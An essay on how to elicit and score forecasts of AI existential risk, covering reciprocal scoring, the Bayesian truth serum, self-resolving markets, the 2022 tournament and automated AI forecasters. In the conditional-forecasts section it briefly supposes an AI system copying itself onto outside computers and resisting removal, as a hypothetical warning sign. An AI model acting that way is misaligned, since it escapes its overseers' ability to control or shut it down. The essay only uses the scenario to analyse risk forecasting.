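Organisers can reward forecasters before the outcome is known by comparing their answers with other people's. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into two groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to aim for the truth, their best strategy is to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it.

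Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing could also settle on an answer that takes little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could win by all answering zero, or by all answering 100 million because a quick search turns up that number. But if they all know that one of them always does serious work, the others have a reason to do the same.

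In June 2021 the researchers tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast ten outcomes that could be checked at the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win the prizes only by lottery. The two competing groups were about equally accurate (median scores of −0.53 and −0.52, where lower is better), and both beat the control group (−0.34). On a second measure, which used the full range of each person's forecasts, the group paid for accuracy did slightly better than the group paid for matching.

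That is a good result for ordinary questions. But the participants could look up the same weather reports and oil prices as the superforecasters, so trying to match the panel was nearly the same task as trying to be right. On extinction from AI, the median forecasts of experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of about eight, and anyone can look them up.

In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster cares partly about the truth and partly about the prize, and therefore reports a weighted average of their own estimate and what they expect others to say. Suppose a worrier's own estimate is 10% and they expect the other group's median to be 0.4%. If they care equally about truth and the prize, they would report 5.2%. If the prize matters nine times as much to them, they would report about 1.4%. The same worrier would report a higher number if the organiser compared them with AI experts,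 so the reported figure depends on the choice of panel as well as on the worrier's own estimate.

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths various policies would prevent, and were paid for matching the other team's estimates. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of the 19 respondents admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the difference averaged only about 15%.

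The teams ranked the policies in a similar order (a correlation of 0.83), which Karger and colleagues take as a sign that the method gives stable answers. Stable answers can still be wrong, however, as when the forecasters' median forecast for total American COVID-19 deaths in 2021 was about 110,000 and the country had already recorded nearly 317,000 by late September.

Private information is another difficulty, because a forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't has a reason to ignore it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This works for an obscure article in a foreign language, but outsiders have no chance of finding the results of a confidential test inside an AI company. An employee who had seen alarming results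 would lose money by basing a forecast on them.

### Surprisingly common answers

In 2004, the behavioural economist Drazen Prelec proposed a different reward, called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer it. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

Suppose 100 AI researchers say whether they put the chance of extinction by 2100 above 10%. On average, they predict that 20% of the group will say yes, but 30% do. Those who said yes score ln(30/20), or 0.41, and those who said no score ln(70/80), or −0.13. Respondents also get points for predicting the split well.

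People do best by answering honestly because they tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. A worried researcher expects more colleagues to be worried than a calm one does, and therefore expects the calm ones to underestimate how many will say yes. So the worried researcher expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts, and the calm one expects the same of "no" for the same reason.

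Karger and colleagues cite a study in which the method made people answer online surveys more honestly. The method seems less promising for AI researchers, because they have seen surveys of their own field. If all of them correctly predicted that 30% would say yes, both answers would score ln(1), or zero, and lying would not lower anyone's score.

### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that can pay forecasters without anyone knowing the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and the final forecast determines what everyone else earns. For example, someone who bought a ticket on extinction for 5 cents gets 10 cents if the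 final forecast is 10%, and 2 cents if it is 2%.

The final forecaster's estimate is used in place of the true outcome because that forecaster has seen the most information. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that each forecaster should be honest if everyone else is honest and enough people with information of their own forecast later. The proof also assumes that the forecasters are fully rational, don't mind risk and began with the same view of how evidence bears on the question. Nobody earns anything if everyone repeats the same number, so lazy agreement is less attractive than under reciprocal scoring.

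Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments to test the design. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) casts doubt on it, on the grounds that the price in such a market is a bubble with no underlying value. It also describes a market on scientific replications whose organisers paid out on the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The traders had expected payouts to depend on the replication results, so their good forecasts don't show that a market would work if traders knew it would settle on its own prices.

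### Smaller events and conditional forecasts

A tournament can score forecasts of smaller events, and conditional forecasts can link those events to extinction. Suppose a worrier and a sceptic choose a warning sign, such as an AI system copying itself onto outside computers and resisting removal before 2030. The worrier gives the sign a 40% chance, and puts the risk of extinction at 20% if it appears and 3.3% if it doesn't. The worrier's overall risk is then 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 3.3%, or about 10%. The sceptic gives the sign a 10% chance, and puts the risk at 1% if it appears and 0.01% if it doesn't, which makes about 0.1% overall.

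In 2030 an organiser can score the 40% against the 10%, but nobody can score the 20% against the 1%, where most of the disagreement lies. The conditional forecasts still allow a check on sincerity. The worrier has said in advance that their estimate should fall to 3.3% if no sign appears. If none appears and their estimate is still 10% in 2031, they should be able to explain what else has changed.

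*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. Their median estimate of the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Anyone can check whether a model has matched the team, but the fivefold increase in risk is still a matter of judgement.

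Conditional forecasts can also mislead people about policy. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous, in which case the risk of extinction is 30% without a pause in development and 15% with one. If AI isn't dangerous, the risk is zero. Suppose also that governments have a 60% chance of agreeing on a pause if AI is dangerous and a 10% chance if it isn't. A good forecaster would then put the risk at 6% if there is a pause and 1.4% if there isn't, even though a pause halves the risk. Karger and colleagues make the same point about mask mandates, which governments are more likely to impose when many people are dying. To avoid this problem, they ask forecasters to assume that the policy takes effect immediately, with everything else unchanged.

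### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was the largest attempt to put some of these ideas into practice. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded people for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

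The AI experts' median forecast for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The tournament also asked about catastrophes. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger defines a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion. This is a problem for self-resolving markets, which assume that people who see each other's forecasts will converge.

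Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because a result was unlikely to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the other participants were. This could mean that people exaggerate when nobody can check, but it would also be natural for someone who sincerely thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable.

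The tournament is better evidence against the idea that experts voice their fears for publicity. An expert who was one of 169 participants could gain far less attention from a high estimate than someone posting on X, but the AI experts' median estimate was still eight times the superforecasters'.

The organisers later brought together 22 people with opposing views to look for questions that would settle the disagreement by 2030. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They expected even one of the best questions they found to close only about one percentage point of that gap.

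### Who was right about AI progress?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve, but the superforecasters did so by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
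| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. Counting them as a single surprise gives odds of roughly 3 to 1 in the experts' favour, whereas multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent would give about 65 to 1. Even the lower odds are a reason to give the experts' views on the pace of AI more weight.

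The experts were less successful with green technology. They expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. One explanation for both results is that specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be correct for AI.

Across all the questions with answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The record therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's figure for extinction. This supports the argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that a good forecasting record can't validate such numbers.

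Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. Someone who always predicts no disaster can likewise build an excellent record until one occurs.

More results will arrive in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on existential risk, has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The result will be a useful test of how well each group understands the pace of AI, but someone can be right about the pace and wrong about whether AI will kill everyone.

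### Newer panels, human and automated

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel has added many questions about events that people will live to see. For instance, the experts expect victims to report $31 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and $25 billion if it is slow. The FBI will publish the actual figure, but someone will also have to judge in 2030 which description of AI progress was correct.

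Forecasts of smaller events can show which side is more accurate only if the two sides disagree about those events. The superforecasters on the panel gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the experts gave 62%. If the event happens, the superforecasters will score only slightly better than the experts, and the difference will be very weak evidence about extinction.

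In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, in which four AI models make the forecasts. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), every week each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation. AIRO's headline number is the median of the four models' probabilities. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the first results with the expert panel's medians. The panel medians used here don't assume slow or rapid progress. A catastrophe again means the death of at least 10% of humanity, and for the first three rows AI must be the direct cause.

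| Catastrophe | Expert panel | AIRO at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| Any cause, by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Any cause, by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

None of these is a forecast of extinction, which would also require the other 90% to die. The individual models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050 also varied widely, from 1.5% to 7.5%. Harford put AIRO's figure for 2050 at less than 5% only weeks after the launch, so the figure may not be very stable.

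AIRO also makes conditional forecasts. The models predict that the best AI system will score 176 on an index of capabilities in March 2027. Conditional on a higher score, one that each model gives only a 25% chance of being beaten, its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of about 1.4. People will be able to check the score in March 2027, but that won't show whether the factor of 1.4 is right.

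The Forecasting Research Institute argues for taking the models seriously because they now forecast about as well as the best people. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* bases this claim on a test that scores forecasts of future events once the outcomes are known. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from July 2024 and come from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute, but two-year-old scores are a weak basis for a claim about how well the best people can forecast now.

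Even if a model clearly beat every human on that test, the test would cover only questions whose outcomes someone survived to check. The model's forecasts also can't show whether a particular person is sincere. Opus 5, a model made by Anthropic, gave the 1.5% figure for 2050, while Hubinger, who works there, puts the chance of a far worse event within ten years above 10%. The gap is a reason to ask him for his evidence, but he could sincerely believe his number whatever the model's forecast is.
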